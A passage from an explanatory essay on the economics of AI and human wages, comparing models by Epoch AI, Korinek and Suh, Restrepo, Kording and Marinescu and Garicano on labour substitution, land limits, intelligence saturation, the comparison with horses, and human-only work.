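Here A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI workers, K is physical capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents add up to one. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour, so it falls when labour grows faster than everything else. With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, the effects are:

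| Change in the economy | Change in wages |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much labour | −84% |
| 100 times as much labour and capital | −37% |
| The same, with technology twice as productive | +26% |

In the short run, human wages could fall because companies can add AI workers much faster than anyone can build physical capital such as railways. In the long run, capital can catch up, but the limited supply of land could still push wages down. Better technology can outweigh both effects, and Epoch AI expects it may do so for many years.

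It argues that this can't last, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must slow eventually, but it is hardly evidence about the next hundred years, when the same growth would multiply productivity by less than three.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because the workforce would shrink. AI workers remove this floor, since they need only hardware and energy. If their owners bid up the price of land to house and power more of them, a day's food could cost more than a day's pay. Epoch AI puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These estimates are guesses and weren't calculated from the formula. They also cover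 only wages, and people might live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when they add a fixed resource to their own model. If minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow and steady, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Restrepo accepts that the AI-free zone no longer works as a guarantee if it has to compete with AI for land, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. In Restrepo's model, the total income from wages and land would still rise, though that wouldn't help people who own no land.

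| Model | Wages | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Grow indefinitely or collapse | Whether human work has a maximum complexity |
| Restrepo | Stay above the level without AI, as a shrinking share of income | Only computing power and skill are scarce |
| Ide and Talamàs (2023) | Rise in total, with gains going to different people | AI always has more problems to work on |
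| Garicano | Collapse for the less skilled only if AI is autonomous and short of work | Cost of defining new tasks for AI |
| Epoch AI | Probably fall below subsistence eventually | Land and energy are essential and limited |

### If AI is cheap and robots are expensive

For some years, AI may be able to do most knowledge work while robots remain too slow or expensive for most physical work. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, model roughly this situation. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching because someone has to be there.

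The two sectors need each other. A better recipe still needs a cook, and at some point further improvements to the recipe stop making the meal better. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. They set the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.6, where anything below 1 means that they are complements. If the sectors start out equally important and physical output stays fixed, total output responds like this:

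| Intelligence output multiplied by | Total output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
| Any amount, however large | 2.8 at most |

Kording and Marinescu calculate that even unlimited intelligence wouldn't triple output. That limit is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured directly, and they borrow their figure from studies of how manufacturers substitute between capital and labour. They cite the weak productivity gains from early chatbots as evidence of saturation, but those systems could do far less than current agents, so their results are a poor guide to where the limit lies.

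As AI takes over knowledge work, people move into physical work. With the baseline settings, wages rise only if total output grows by a larger percentage than the number of people doing physical work. About 44% of US workers are in manual occupations. If everyone else joined them, the physical workforce would grow 2.3-fold, so wages would rise only if output grew by more than that. If we count only the 30% of workers whose jobs require using their feet or legs, output would have to grow more than 3.4-fold.

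In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. Marinescu has warned that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks, according to Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. But the baseline holds the amount of AI fixed while the range of tasks it can do expands. When Kording and Marinescu let the amount of AI double every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling. In practice, companies are adding AI quickly, so the fall is far from certain.

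The model also assumes that people move freely between the sectors. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so electricians might do very well for some years while former accountants compete for warehouse jobs. High robot prices would still give warehouse workers some protection, because employers have no reason to buy a robot that costs more than a worker.

### If both are cheap: the comparison with horses

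Once robots are cheap too, people have no large group of tasks left to move into. Pessimists compare this with what engines did to horses. Early railways increased the demand for horses, which still had to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. Engines later replaced horses on farms and roads as well, and a horse's work was soon worth less than the cost of its feed.

Optimists reply that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at everything horses did, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. This does give people a comparative advantage, but it may be worth little. In the example of accounts and calls above, the machine was 20 times as fast as the person at one task and twice as fast at the other, and the person's hour was still worth only $2. The difference between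 tasks determines which one people do, but it raises their pay only if machines are scarce or can't do that task at all.

A better reply is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer with a tractor grows far more food than one with a horse. Technology and investment have raised wages in this way even as the number of workers grew enormously. But a machine that can do every task can also drive the tractor, so this protects people only while some tasks still require a person.

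Unlike horses, people also own property and vote. If they own the machines, or tax those who do, they can live well even if their labour is worth little. This seems the most important difference, but it doesn't show that wages will stay high.

Garicano argues that people would lose their work to machines, as horses did, only if three conditions held together: AI was autonomous, there was more computing power than work for it, and new tasks cost too much to define. The equivalent conditions held for horses. Engines didn't need a horse's help, factories could build as many engines as people would buy, and nobody found enough new work that needed a horse.

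Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether people would be better off with cheap robots or expensive ones. One view is that the worst case is a robot only slightly cheaper than a person, because it would replace workers without making anyone much richer. The warehouse worker's $34 an hour shows what is right and wrong with this:

| Robot's cost for an hour of human work | Most the employer would pay a person for that hour | Saved by using the robot instead of paying $34 |
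|---|---|---|
| $40 | $34 or more | Nothing |
| $33 | $33 | $1 |
| $2 | $2 | $32 |

A $33 robot creates very little new wealth, but a worker can compete with it by accepting a dollar less. No one can live on the pay that would match a $2 robot. People who have only their labour to sell are therefore better off when robots are expensive. Cheap robots benefit people who own shares in robot companies, or who receive a large enough part of the $32 saving through lower prices or public benefits. The claim that workers fare worst when robots are only slightly cheaper than they are holds mainly where pay can't adjust, such as under a minimum wage or a union agreement.

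### Work that a person has to do

Even if machines can do every job cheaply, the wage ceiling doesn't apply where customers want a human or the law requires one. Korinek and Suh call such jobs nostalgic and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They show that if there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines are technically able to do all work.

Legal requirements for human involvement can protect pay for a long time. Some AI systems beat radiologists on benchmarks by 2017, yet Garicano reports that demand and pay for radiologists had reached record levels by 2025, partly because liability rules keep a person responsible for each case. But such requirements may preserve few jobs. If an accountant has to sign each tax return and AI does everything else, one accountant might sign the returns that 20 used to prepare. Legislators can also change the law, and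 will face pressure to do so if machines become clearly better. Korinek and Suh note that leaving verdicts to human judges could be hard to defend if AI judges turned out to be fairer.

Customers' preferences may be harder to change when the person is part of what they are buying. Someone who goes to hear a friend sing wouldn't accept a better singer, human or machine, instead. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends very far. A parent with a sick child would probably choose the AI that gives the best diagnosis over a doctor with a kinder manner. Preferences also don't protect workers when customers can't tell a person from a machine. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest that makes deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

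None of these models measures how much of the economy human-only work could cover. A simple calculation shows how much it would have to cover. Korinek and Suh assume that labour now receives 66% of income. Suppose that in future people earn money only from human-only work, and that everything customers spend on it goes to the people who do it. For total pay to match today's, that work has to attract this share of all spending:

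| Growth of the whole economy | Share of spending needed |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| 2.8 times | 24% |
| 10 times | 7% |
| 50 times | 1.3% |

The richer machines make the economy, the smaller the share of income people would have to spend on work done by humans for its own sake. If intelligence saturation limits the economy to 2.8 times its current size, that share would be almost a quarter, which seems a lot. If the economy grows tenfold, the share would be 7%, which looks achievable because spending tends to shift toward whatever machines haven't made cheap. At the 18% yearly growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the economy would grow tenfold in 14 years.

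Even if total pay for human work matched today's, each worker's pay might not. A singer can perform for millions of people through a recording, while a carer can look after only a few, so the money could go mostly to a few performers or be spread across many carers. It would also have to come from whoever owned the machines. If a few families owned most of them, everyone else's pay would depend on how many human services those families wanted to buy.
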